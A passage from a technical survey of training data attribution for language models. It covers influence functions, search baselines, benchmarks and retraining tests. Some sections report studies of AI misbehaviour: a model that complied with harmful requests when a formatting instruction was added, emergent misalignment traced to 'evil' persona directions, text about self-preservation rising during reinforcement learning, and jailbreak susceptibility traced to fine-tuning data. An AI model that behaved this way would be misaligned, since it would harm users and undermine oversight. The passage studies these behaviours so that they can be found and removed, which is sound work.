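Bao and colleagues tested the formula on BLOOMZ-560m, which was made by fine-tuning BLOOM-560m on many tasks. They turned facts into questions such as "Where was X born?" and ranked Wikipedia sentences by their influence on the correct answer. They counted a sentence as correct if it expressed the fact. Over three trials of 200 questions, they compared the two-stage formula with the single-stage one, BM25, hidden-state similarity and plain gradient dot products.

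With damping of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸, the two-stage formula had the highest MRR and Recall@10. At 10⁻⁴, it differed only slightly from the single-stage formula and plain gradients, because heavy damping largely removes the curvature correction. The method also absorbs α into the damping for the fine-tuning stage, so changing that damping changes how strongly the formula ties the two models together. An investigator tracing an unknown cause has no labelled answers to use in choosing the damping. Even at its best, the method was far from perfect at finding the supporting sentences.

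Each candidate set in the test contained all the correct sentences, BM25's top 100, 100 random sentences with the same answer and 100 other random ones. Candidate recall for the correct sentences was therefore 100%. The test did not use the embedding search, so its results apply only to the scoring stage.

The embedding search appears in a case study of dolly-v2-3b, an instruction-following model with about 3 billion parameters. When asked where fortune cookies originated, the model incorrectly answered China. The most influential Wikipedia article in the search was the one on fortune cookies, which says that they are not a tradition in China, that they most likely came from Japanese immigrants to the United States, and that bakers in Kyoto made a very similar cookie in the 19th century.

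Bao and colleagues present this as a way to check whether an answer has a reliable source. It works well for that, since the article exposes the mistake, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the mistake. The article mentions China and Chinese restaurants, so it could have strengthened the association between the cookies and China despite stating the opposite. But a search by meaning would return an article about fortune cookies as a candidate for any answer to this question. Without retraining, one can't tell whether the article caused the error, worked against it or made little difference.

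The evidence for the pipeline's scoring stage is a quantitative test on a pool that always contained the answer. For the search stage, there are only a few examples, with no known cause. Neither the test nor the examples show how often the complete pipeline finds the pretraining text responsible for a fine-tuned model's behaviour.

### Using checkpoints to find the stage

If a developer has released the model from the end of each stage, an investigator can give each version the same prompts and see after which stage the behaviour appears. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, did this for a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2. The fine-tuned model refused certain harmful requests, but after preference training it often complied if the request also included a harmless formatting instruction.

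In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the web version of the study, one example is a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor. The fine-tuned and preference-trained versions of the model both refused it every time. When the researchers added "(no more than 50 words)", the fine-tuned model still always refused, but the preference-trained one complied 95% of the time. On 120 such prompts from real users, with 100 answers to each, the fine-tuned model almost never complied, while the preference-trained model that the researchers retrained as a baseline complied 7.63% of the time.

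This comparison narrowed the search from billions of documents to 378,341 preference pairs. The developers had generated the answers with 20 language models and used GPT-4o to choose the best one for each prompt. Nobody had planted the harmful examples, which makes this a more realistic test than most.

Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs with a probe, a direction in the model's internal activations:

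1. They generated 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour, each with a harmful answer from the preference-trained model and a refusal from the fine-tuned model.
2. They ran both answers through the fine-tuned model, averaged the activations at layer 20 over each answer, and subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful answer's.
3. They averaged these 150 differences to get the probe.
4. For each preference pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's average activation from the chosen answer's.
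5. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of this difference to the probe.

The last two steps, like the DPO gradient, use the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. In most of the highest-ranked pairs, the prompt was a harmful or explicit request, and the chosen answer complied while the rejected one refused.

For comparison, they adapted the gradient method LESS to the DPO loss and had GPT-5-mini rate the toxicity of both answers in each pair. They then removed the highest-ranked pairs, or swapped their labels, and repeated preference training from the fine-tuned checkpoint. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses after this retraining.

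| Ranking method | Cost | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | $320 | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Probe | $30 | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Toxicity ratings | $500 | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs cut the rate by 63%, and swapping their labels cut it by 78%. Ranking the whole dataset on one H100 graphics processor took 12 hours with the probe and 128 hours with LESS. The 12 hours don't include building the probe, which began with 8,000 generated prompts and 100 answers under each condition.

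The probe's advantage in accuracy is less clear. For an investigator who wants a short list of responsible examples, the first column matters most, and LESS and the toxicity ratings beat the probe there. Removing 12,000 pairs chosen by LESS also worked almost as well as removing 30,000 chosen by the probe, and the difference was within the margin of error. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients are good at finding the closest matches but become noisy further down the ranking.

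Removing randomly chosen examples also changed the rate, from 6.67% to 8.18%, which gives some idea of the noise between training runs. Swapping 30,000 random pairs reduced it to 4.96%, so part of the benefit of swapping does not come from the ranking. Removing examples had little effect on mathematics or instruction following, but swapping 30,000 pairs lowered the score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%, however the pairs were chosen.

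They also tried removing every pair with an answer from any of the four language models that seemed most responsible. In the best case, this cut the harmful rate to 1.17%. But each ranking method picked a different set of four, and removing any of the sets reported in the paper at least halved the rate. This is good evidence that the mix of source models matters, but not that particular models were responsible.

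### Where a behaviour appears and where it comes from

If a behaviour first appears between two checkpoints, earlier training may still have made it possible. When Xiao and Aranguri added their probe to the fine-tuned model's activations, its compliance with the harmful requests rose from 0% to 29%. The model was therefore already capable of the behaviour after fine-tuning, and preference training made it more likely.

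Bao and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised BLOOM's accuracy on factual questions from 5% to 46%, counting an answer as correct if it was among the model's top three. On the original sentences with the answer missing, accuracy barely changed, from 25.5% to 26.3%. Fine-tuning apparently taught the model to answer questions using facts it already had. Someone who compared only its answers to questions before and after fine-tuning would search the fine-tuning data for facts that came from pretraining.

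*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) makes the same point about OLMo 2. The base model failed 194 of 400 tests of recalling information from the prompt. Failures fell to 58 after fine-tuning, 49 after preference training and 48 after reinforcement learning. According to the paper, the comparison doesn't show which stage formed the underlying ability or isolate the effect of any one training objective.

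Comparing only the end of each stage can also hide changes within a stage. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 models produced text suggestive of instrumental convergence, the pursuit of things like power or self-preservation as a means to other goals. In the 7-billion-parameter model, such text became more common early in reinforcement learning, then fell below its level at the end of fine-tuning. Comparing only the two endpoints would show the net decrease but miss the earlier rise.

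Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origins of emergent misalignment in pretraining data. They found directions in four models' activations that fine-tuning on harmful advice had strengthened, such as one for an "evil" persona. Strengthening a single direction in a well-behaved model could produce misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these directions, and found stories about villains and domination.

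Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The format or phrasing of fine-tuning examples therefore matters, as well as their subject. The negative result doesn't rule out the web documents as a cause, because text can have a different effect in pretraining than in fine-tuning. The researchers also had to use another corpus because the models' real pretraining data were secret.

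### Tracing lost safety to fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can make a model easier to manipulate even when none of the examples looks harmful. Reddy and colleagues used their fast version of LoRIF to find the examples responsible. They first tested it on emergent misalignment, using 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 matching examples of secure code. They measured how similar each example's gradient was to the gradients of harmful, unrelated answers from a model fine-tuned on the insecure code. An insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model (chance is 50%).

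They then compared the gradients of all the fine-tuning examples in Tulu 3 with those of 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset, and removed the 20% of examples that were most similar, about 188,000. They fine-tuned three small models on the rest and attacked them with harmful requests followed by a string of tokens optimised to make the model comply. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

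| Model | All of Tulu 3 | 20% removed by a language model judge | 20% removed by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The largest relative reduction was 22%, for Qwen, and the models kept most of their other abilities. The judge, which rated the content of each example, was almost useless here, although toxicity ratings had worked well on OLMo 2's preference pairs. The pairs responsible for the behaviour in OLMo 2 openly showed a model complying with harmful requests. In Tulu 3, the damage seems to come from examples that look harmless, so only a method based on their effect on training is likely to find them.

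The removed examples more often included Python errors, simple coding tasks and arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may teach a general habit of complying, but they did not test this. Their experiment shows that the 20% matter as a group, but not which of those examples cause harm. They also computed the gradients with a different, smaller model, Qwen 3 0.6B, which makes the method convenient for cleaning a dataset but less suitable for explaining why a particular model gave a particular answer.

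### Choosing which stage to search first

An investigator with access to checkpoints can proceed as follows:

1. Turn the behaviour into a rate. Write a fixed set of prompts, sample many answers to each, and include control prompts without the suspected trigger. The problem in OLMo 2 would not have shown up without the formatting instructions.
2. If the output has distinctive wording, run an exact-match search over all the stages, as OLMoTrace does for OLMo 2. This takes seconds and may point to a stage immediately.
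3. Measure the rate at the end of each stage and at a few points within it. A base model may not respond to questions, so give it a sentence to complete or measure the probability of the output.
4. Start with the stage in which the rate rises most, using the table below.
5. Remove the highest-ranked examples and repeat training from the checkpoint before that stage. Remove the same number at random in another run for comparison.
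6. If the behaviour survives, search the stage before.

| Where the behaviour first appears | What to search | How to rank it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Pretraining and mid-training text | Several searches for candidates, then an influence function, with two curvature corrections if the query comes from the fine-tuned model |
| After supervised fine-tuning | All the conversations | Compressed gradients, or a probe if the examples are likely to show the behaviour |
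| After preference training | All the pairs | The difference between chosen and rejected answers, by gradient or probe |
| During reinforcement learning | The rewards, then any saved answers | Rewards for answers to the same prompt with and without the behaviour |

Without checkpoints, the kind of behaviour is the best guide to which stage to search first. Pretraining is the natural place to start for a fact or a quotation, and post-training for a refusal, a tone or a statement the model makes about itself. If the behaviour gives no clear indication, post-training is the better first choice, because an investigator can score every example there instead of relying on a candidate search that may miss relevant ones.

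## Tests in which the responsible documents are known

When an assistant misbehaves, nobody has a list of the training examples that caused it, so there is nothing to check a ranking against. Researchers therefore create a behaviour themselves. They write documents that state something found nowhere else, train a model on them along with other text, and then ask the model about it. The model can only have learned the answer from these documents, so a good attribution method should rank them first.

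A poor result is informative, because a method that can't find ten marked documents among a few thousand has little chance with billions. A good result is harder to interpret, because the scoring relies on several assumptions. It assumes that the model didn't already know the answer, which researchers can check by questioning the model before training or by training a second model without the marked documents, as Sindlinger and colleagues did. It also assumes that every marked document is responsible. If 50 documents state the same fact, the model may have learned it mainly from a few, and a method that correctly gave the others low scores would be penalised. Finally, it assumes that all other documents are irrelevant, although one like the notice about Anna Nowak can help a model produce the right sentence without containing the fact.

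These tests therefore measure how well a method finds supporting documents that should have mattered as a group, but not how much each one influenced the model.

### The first fact-tracing benchmark

Akyürek and colleagues built the first such benchmark for facts in language models. They made 1.56 million training examples by taking Wikipedia sentences from T-REx and hiding a name in each. They then fine-tuned mT5, a Google model that fills in missing text, to restore the names. The queries were template sentences expressing the same facts. For the main comparison, they kept only facts for which the right answer was not among mT5's top three guesses before fine-tuning but was its top guess afterwards.

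Scoring every example for every query would have taken too much computation, so each query had its own small pool of examples. Each pool contained all the correct examples, BM25's top 100, and 200 random examples, half of them chosen to have the same answer as the query. Bao and colleagues later used the same mix.

They also made a synthetic dataset about numbered entities. Each entity has four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and relations between entities are worded in different ways, so queries share fewer words with the correct examples. The table shows the best version of each method.

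| Method | Real facts, MRR | Real facts, Recall@10 | Synthetic facts, MRR | Synthetic facts, share of top ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.776 | 0.609 | 0.877 | 52.0% |
| TracIn | 0.624 | 0.575 | 1.000 | 99.5% |
| Hidden states | 0.643 | 0.579 | 0.996 | 97.1% |
| TracIn and hidden states combined | 0.677 | 0.616 | 1.000 | 98.1% |

For real facts, BM25 was clearly the best at ranking a correct example near the top, even though it doesn't use the model. This result would also hold in a search of the whole dataset, because the pool favours the other methods. The pool always includes BM25's own top 100, so its results are the same as in a full search, while the other methods have to rank correct examples above only a few hundred wrong ones instead of more than a million. For the same reason, TracIn, which did best on synthetic facts, might not do so in a full search.

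The assumption that the model learned only from the marked examples also fails for the real facts, because mT5's pretraining data included all of Wikipedia. If the model had already partly learned a fact, the fine-tuning examples for it would have small gradients, a problem that Akyürek and colleagues call saturation. TracIn's MRR was 0.624 with checkpoints from pretraining but only 0.486 with checkpoints from fine-tuning, when the model's answers became correct.

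A later experiment casts more doubt on the labels. Yu and colleagues removed all 11,522 examples labelled as stating any of 50 facts, then fine-tuned a smaller version of mT5 on the remaining data. Accuracy on those facts fell by only 9 percentage points, from about 86%. The model must have learned most of what it needed from other examples or from pretraining. BM25's high score on this dataset therefore shows that it finds sentences stating a fact, but is little evidence of whether it finds the causes of an answer.

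### DATE-LM and the swapped answers

*DATE-LM* compares attribution methods on Pythia 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. Two of its three tasks, tracing facts and finding unsafe examples, have known answers, but the third, selecting useful training data, does not.

The factual task is designed to remove the advantage that shared words give BM25. It uses 20 pairs of answers, such as Italy and Canada, and replaces one with the other in half of the relevant training examples. The false claim about caciocavallo is one result. After training, a model might complete "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada", and the method has to find the training examples with the same swap. These examples share the word "Canada" with the query but not Ferrero's name, and true statements about Canada can also contain that word.

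The table shows Recall@50 among 5,473 training examples. The last column gives results for 285 facts from Akyürek and colleagues' dataset, in a pool of 6,708.

| Method | Swapped answers, Pythia 1B | Swapped answers, Llama 3.2 1B | Swapped answers, Llama 3.1 8B | Older facts, Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 | 0.858 |
| Hidden states | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 | 0.450 |
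| Plain gradients | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 | 0.049 |
| Plain gradients, normalised | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 | 0.129 |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 | 0.165 |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | Not tested | 0.087 |

BM25 ranked first on the older facts but last or nearly last on the swapped ones. It did better by MRR, scoring 0.771 for Pythia, about the same as EK-FAC's 0.766. This means it usually found one correct example quickly but missed most of the others, whereas a search stage needs to find most of the correct examples.

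*DATE-LM* attributes the reversal to the loss of shared words. This probably explains BM25's fall, but it explains the gradient methods' rise less completely. The older facts are true, so the models may have learned many of them before fine-tuning, whereas they are unlikely to have learned the planted errors by then.

The results for the small models also rest on few queries. Pythia produced the planted error for only 9% of the held-out questions, compared with 44% for Llama 3.1 8B. The size of the dataset implies about 275 held-out questions, so Pythia had roughly 25 usable queries. BM25 ignores the model, yet its recall varies from 0.236 to 0.313, which gives some idea of how much the choice of queries affects recall.

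The other known-answer task hides fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones. In a harder version, the harmless data also include refusals of harmful requests. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over three sets of unsafe examples. With Llama 3.1 8B, adding the refusals lowered the score from 0.989 to 0.585 for hidden states and from 0.627 to 0.372 for LESS. The score for Wildguard, a classifier that labels each conversation by its content, only fell from 0.827 to 0.817. The attribution methods often mistook a refusal for an unsafe answer on a similar subject.

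These scores come from queries that pair each prompt with an answer from the unsafe dataset. When the designers used Pythia's own unsafe answers instead, LESS's score on one set fell from a perfect 1.000 to 0.002, where a random ranking would score about 0.007. Someone investigating a real model usually starts from its own answers, so the main results may greatly overstate how well the methods would work in practice.

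### The Controlled Attribution Benchmark

Yu and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks differ in training data, queries and tasks simultaneously, so it is hard to tell why methods rank differently from one benchmark to another. Their Controlled Attribution Benchmark is designed to vary one property at a time. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on two kinds of invented knowledge.

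In the function task, the model learns functions that each return one fixed value. For example, f2 returns v2 for any input. Both names are new to the model's vocabulary, so it could not have learned the connection in pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote documents of about 140 words in seven formats, such as tutorials and software tests. Queries have the form "The output of f2(67) is", which none of these documents uses.

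In the routing task, the model learns rules for sorting objects at a depot. A suitcase might go to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue otherwise, whatever its other properties. The query describes a new combination of properties and uses a noun absent from the training documents, such as "valise".

The benchmark varies the number of differently worded documents that state each fact, from 1 to 50. One version of the function task adds a distractor for every document. Each distractor is a single line, such as "The output of g2(41) is v2", that has the same form and answer as the query but names a different function.

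Each fact has N documents, and the score is the share of those documents ranked in the top N. A random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors. The table gives results for 50 facts. The two versions of TRAK differ in how much they compress each gradient.

| Method | 1 document per function | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 50, with distractors | Routing rules, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
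| TRAK, 4,000 numbers | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Hidden states | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The score for the standard version of TRAK fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents rose. Much of this drop comes from compressing the gradients, since the version with longer vectors still found half of the documents. Apparently 4,000 numbers per gradient were enough to distinguish 50 documents but not 2,500.

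As the number of documents per fact rises from one to 50, the pool also grows, from 50 documents to 2,500. Yu and colleagues kept training at about 1,000 steps, so the model trained on each document 200 times when there was one per fact, but only four times when there were 50. Pool size is probably the smaller problem, because changing the number of facts affected most methods much less than changing the number of documents per fact. EK-FAC was an exception. With ten documents per function, its recall fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the number of functions doubled from 50 to 100.

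Fine-tuning also lowered the models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 49.5% to between 19.7% and 33.9%. Gradients from models this degraded may behave differently from those of a working assistant.

A distractor saying that g2 returns v2 does not support the claim that f2 does, but it does train the model to write v2 after a phrase like the one in the query, so it could have raised the probability of the correct answer. The benchmark penalises a method for ranking such a line highly, but we would have to retrain the model without the line to find out whether the method was wrong.

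### Evidence in a few tokens

Yu and colleagues examined the influence scores of individual tokens to find out why the gradient methods did so badly. A document's score is the average of its tokens' scores. In a function document of about 240 tokens, only a few carry the fact, mainly the occurrences of v2. Averaging mixes their scores with the mostly noisy scores of headings, code and ordinary prose.

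The training loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token probability p, the usual loss is −log p, and its gradient is −∇p / p. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)), with gradient −∇p / (p(1 − p)). Comparing the two gives

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

The usual loss therefore shrinks the gradient of any token that the model predicts confidently. If the model has learned to predict v2 with probability 0.99, that token's gradient is multiplied by 0.01. For an unpredictable word with probability 0.2, it is multiplied by 0.8. The tokens that state the fact contribute very little to the gradient because the model has learned them so well, which is the saturation problem again, within a single document.

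For example, suppose v2 occurs five times in a document, with a score of 2 each time under the log-odds loss, and the other 235 tokens have random scores of about 0.1 in either direction. The usual loss multiplies the scores of the five occurrences by 0.01, so they contribute only 5 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.1 in total. It reduces the random scores to about 0.08, and these typically add up to about 0.08 × √235 = 1.2, positive or negative, which obscures the contribution from v2. With the log-odds loss, the five occurrences contribute 10 and the random scores only about 1.5.

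This suggests two fixes: computing gradients with the log-odds loss, and averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document, which leaves out most of the noise. The table shows recall averaged over different numbers of documents per fact.

| Task | Method | Original score | Top ten tokens only | Log-odds only | Both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
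| Functions | Plain gradients | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions | TrackStar | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Functions with distractors | EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors | Plain gradients | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Functions with distractors | TrackStar | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Routing rules | EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Routing rules | Plain gradients | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
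| Routing rules | TrackStar | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Changing the loss and adding up scores instead of averaging them, used together, raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. Without distractors, changing the loss was enough for the function task. With distractors, changing the loss helped little on its own, because averaging divides a distractor's score by only about 12 tokens and a full document's score by about 240. Adding up the log-odds scores instead raised recall for plain gradients from 0.05 to 0.85. TrackStar's recall did not recover. Yu and colleagues suspect that its unit normalisation still favours short documents, though they did not check this.

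Results were weaker on the routing task, where EK-FAC found only 55% of the correct documents even with both repairs. A routing document sets out a rule through eight worked cases and several sentences, so the evidence is more spread out than a single value such as v2. The best number of tokens to keep was also larger for this task, and an investigator who didn't already know the correct documents would have no obvious way to choose it.

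Changing the loss also changes what the score means. The model was trained on the usual loss, so a token it predicts confidently at the final checkpoint would have little effect on another training step. The log-odds score may reflect what the token taught the model before it became confident. Some evidence suggests that using log-odds helps to find influential examples as well as labelled ones. In the mT5 experiment, removing EK-FAC's highest-ranked examples and retraining lowered accuracy on the 50 facts by 30 points when the scores used the original loss and by 44 when they used log-odds. For TRAK, the drop grew from 8 points to 40. Keeping only the top ten tokens made little further difference.

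### What BM25's scores depend on

BM25 gets near-perfect results in the Controlled Attribution Benchmark because the queries share distinctive words with the responsible documents. The name f2 appears in the query and in every document about f2, but in no other documents. In the routing task, each rule has its own property words. Any search engine that indexes words would find these documents, and Yu and colleagues recommend that future datasets avoid this shortcut.

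Even the small loss with distractors probably comes from a shared rare word, in this case the query's number. The distractors and queries both use inputs from 1 to 100, while the documents that state the facts avoid this range. About 25 of the 2,500 distractors would contain the query's number by chance, and BM25 would give that number a high weight because it is rare.

Invented facts often have this problem, because a new fact needs a new name. The fictional articles in DataDignity also contain unusual names, although Li and colleagues added anti-documents that keep the name and remove the answer. The swapped answers in DATE-LM avoid invented names, and BM25 found less than a third of the correct examples in that test. BM25's score in a known-answer test therefore depends heavily on whether the designers left a rare word in both the query and the correct documents. These tests are a reasonable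 guide for tracing a fact about a named person, but a poor one for tracing flattery or a habit of refusing, which may not involve any distinctive words.

### Scoring the search and the ranking separately

None of these tests covers the whole two-stage pipeline. Akyürek and colleagues put the correct examples into every pool, and the other two benchmarks score every document, so a search cannot miss the correct documents. The pools are also small, though computing the EK-FAC scores for a pool of 5,000 documents in the Controlled Attribution Benchmark still took 39 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about six seconds for BM25. These results may not hold for larger collections, since TRAK performed far worse when Chang and colleagues moved from hundreds of sentences to millions.

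Research on recommendation systems has a similar problem. *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (2026) distinguishes realistic scores, which use only the candidates that a search returns, from "injection-oracle" scores, for which the researchers add the correct item by hand. Injection-oracle scores can be much higher, because a reranker cannot recover an item that the search missed. *LUCid* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, also notes this limit on rerankers.

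Attribution papers could avoid this confusion by reporting two numbers:

- candidate recall, here the share of the marked documents that the search keeps
- ranking quality, the share of those kept documents that the influence method places in its final list

The recall of the whole pipeline is the recall of the search multiplied by the recall of the influence method on the documents the search returns. Published results for functions with distractors show how much the search can matter. With 50 documents per function, BM25's top 50 contain 89% of the correct documents, while the top 50 by hidden states contain almost none. EK-FAC with both repairs ranks the full pool perfectly, but if it scored only 50 candidates, the pipeline would find at most 89% of the correct documents after a BM25 search and almost none after a search by hidden states.

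Reporting both numbers also helps in choosing the number of candidates. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) describes a search engine trained for queries that are only indirectly related to the right documents. In its mathematics task, the top 100 results contained 41% of the correct documents and the top 1,000 contained 87%. Suppose an attribution search had the same recall for 100 queries with ten correct documents each, and the final list has ten places. The ranking quality in this table is invented, and falls as the pool grows because more wrong documents could take those places.

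| | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct documents kept by the search | 410 of 1,000 | 870 of 1,000 |
| Candidate recall | 41% | 87% |
| Ranking quality | 90% | 60% |
| Correct documents in the final lists | 369 | 522 |
| Recall of the whole pipeline | 36.9% | 52.2% |

The smaller pool looks better if only ranking quality is reported, although the pipeline finds 153 more correct documents with the larger one. With 100 candidates, a perfect influence method would raise the pipeline's recall only from 36.9% to 41%. With 1,000, it would raise recall from 52.2% to 87%, so improving the influence method is much more worthwhile with the larger pool.

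For MRR, a query whose candidates include no correct document should count as zero. If this happens for 30 of 100 queries, and the MRR for the other 70 is 0.8, the pipeline's MRR is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

*Neural Methods for Effective, Efficient, and Exposure-Aware Information Retrieval* (2020) describes a document-search competition in which some entries reordered a supplied list of 100 candidates and others searched the whole collection. The best candidate list from a full search scored 22.9% higher than the supplied list, but the best full search beat the best reordering by only 0.9% on the quality of the top ten results. Better candidate recall may therefore matter little to someone who needs a few good documents, but someone trying to remove every source of a behaviour would need to find them all.

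## Tests that change the training data

Planted facts show whether a method can find the documents that state something. To find out whether its top-ranked examples affect the model, researchers change those examples and measure the result. This works even for behaviours that nobody planted, such as a habit of refusing. There are four common ways to do it:

- Remove the examples and train again without them.
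- Reweight them, for example by counting their loss twice.
- Rewrite them, usually by keeping the prompt and replacing the answer.
- Unlearn them, by training the finished model to make their text less likely.

Unlearning takes the least computation because it starts from the finished model. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) applied it to whole datasets, unlearning each one and measuring how the model's performance on a test set changed. Unlearning only approximates never having trained on the data, because unlearning one text can also damage what the model learned from others.

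Any change to the training data changes the model a little, so a test needs a comparison. Suppose a model flatters users in 40% of its answers. Removing 1,000 random examples lowers this to 38%, removing the 1,000 that a search engine ranks highest lowers it to 30%, and removing the influence method's top 1,000 lowers it to 24%. The search engine's selection lowers the rate by 8 points more than random removal, and the influence method's selection lowers it by another 6. Without the search engine comparison, a reader would credit all 14 points to the influence method.

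### The linear datamodeling score

Removing the top-ranked examples tests only one prediction. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which comes from *TRAK* (2023), tests predictions about many random changes to the training data:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, each containing the same fraction of it, such as half.
2. Train R models on each subset with different random seeds, and average their losses on the query.
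3. Predict the result for each subset by adding up the influence scores of the examples in it.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted and by measured result, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if there is no relationship and −1 if the order is reversed.
5. Average the correlation over all the queries.

For the toy corpus about Marie Curie, one could use the leave-one-out influences as scores and test four subsets of three documents. A larger sum of scores for a subset predicts a lower loss. The losses here are invented.

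| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Loss after retraining | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, E, F | 0.422 | 1 | 0.35 | 2 |
| A, B, C | 0.339 | 2 | 0.30 | 1 |
| D, E, F | 0.212 | 3 | 0.62 | 3 |
| B, C, D | 0.129 | 4 | 0.70 | 4 |

Only the top two subsets are in the wrong order, so the correlation is 0.8.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets and up to 2,000 queries. Training five models on each of 100 subsets, a common choice, requires 500 models in total, so researchers mostly calculate the LDS for small models.

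As Yu and colleagues point out, the LDS tests something different from benchmarks with known answers. A high LDS requires roughly correct scores across the whole dataset, while an investigator mainly needs the highest-ranked examples to be right. The LDS is also poorly suited to the two-stage pipeline, which has no influence scores for examples outside the candidate set.

Adding up scores causes another problem when examples can replace one another. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a task with four groups of examples in two pairs, where training succeeds only if the data include a group from each pair. Of the six ways to choose two groups, four succeed and two fail. All four groups are equally important, so each gets a score of 1/4, and every choice sums to 1/2. No individual scores that are equal for equally important groups can separate the successes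 from the failures. In a harder version with twelve groups, a model that predicted each subset's result directly had a rank correlation of 0.164 with the measured results. Reducing its predictions to sums of individual scores lowered the correlation to 0.031.

### Noise between training runs

Random variation between training runs lowers the LDS even when a method's predictions are perfect. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculated by how much. Let λ be the variance that comes from random seeds divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. Averaging over R runs divides the seed variance by R. The remaining noise is unrelated to the predictions, so it adds to the spread of the measured results without making them agree any better. The correlation therefore shrinks:

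measured correlation = noise-free correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

The formula is exact for ordinary correlation, which differed from Spearman correlation by at most about 0.02 in their tests. The table uses their estimates of λ to show the score a perfect method would get.

| Model and data | λ | One run per subset | Five runs per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, small photographs | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
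| BERT, pairs of questions and sentences | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

A published LDS of 0.4 could therefore reflect a very good method tested with one run per subset or a mediocre one tested with five. Vary and colleagues recommend estimating the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correcting for it. This reproduced the usual five-run score just as accurately with two to five times fewer retrained models.

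*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that noise often dominated the measured effect of a single example, and that larger models amplified the noise. According to *f-INE* (2025), an example with little influence in one run may matter in the next, so deleting it on the evidence of a single run can backfire. Li and colleagues, who developed LoRIF, trained 2,550 small models to measure the effects of removing 50 examples one at a time. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out a different one of those examples. Models with the same seed shared the same starting parameters and order of examples, which cancels part of the noise.

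### Altering what a model learns from

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested whether models learn facts from the documents that a search finds. They used the versions of OLMo 2 with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Since the order of OLMo 2's training data is public, they could return to an early checkpoint and repeat part of pretraining with altered documents:

1. They chose facts that the model had learned by a certain checkpoint, meaning that it answered correctly there for the first time and at every later checkpoint they tested.
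2. They searched the batch of training data just before that checkpoint for documents matching those facts.
3. They replaced the matching documents with unrelated ones, nearly always of exactly the same length.
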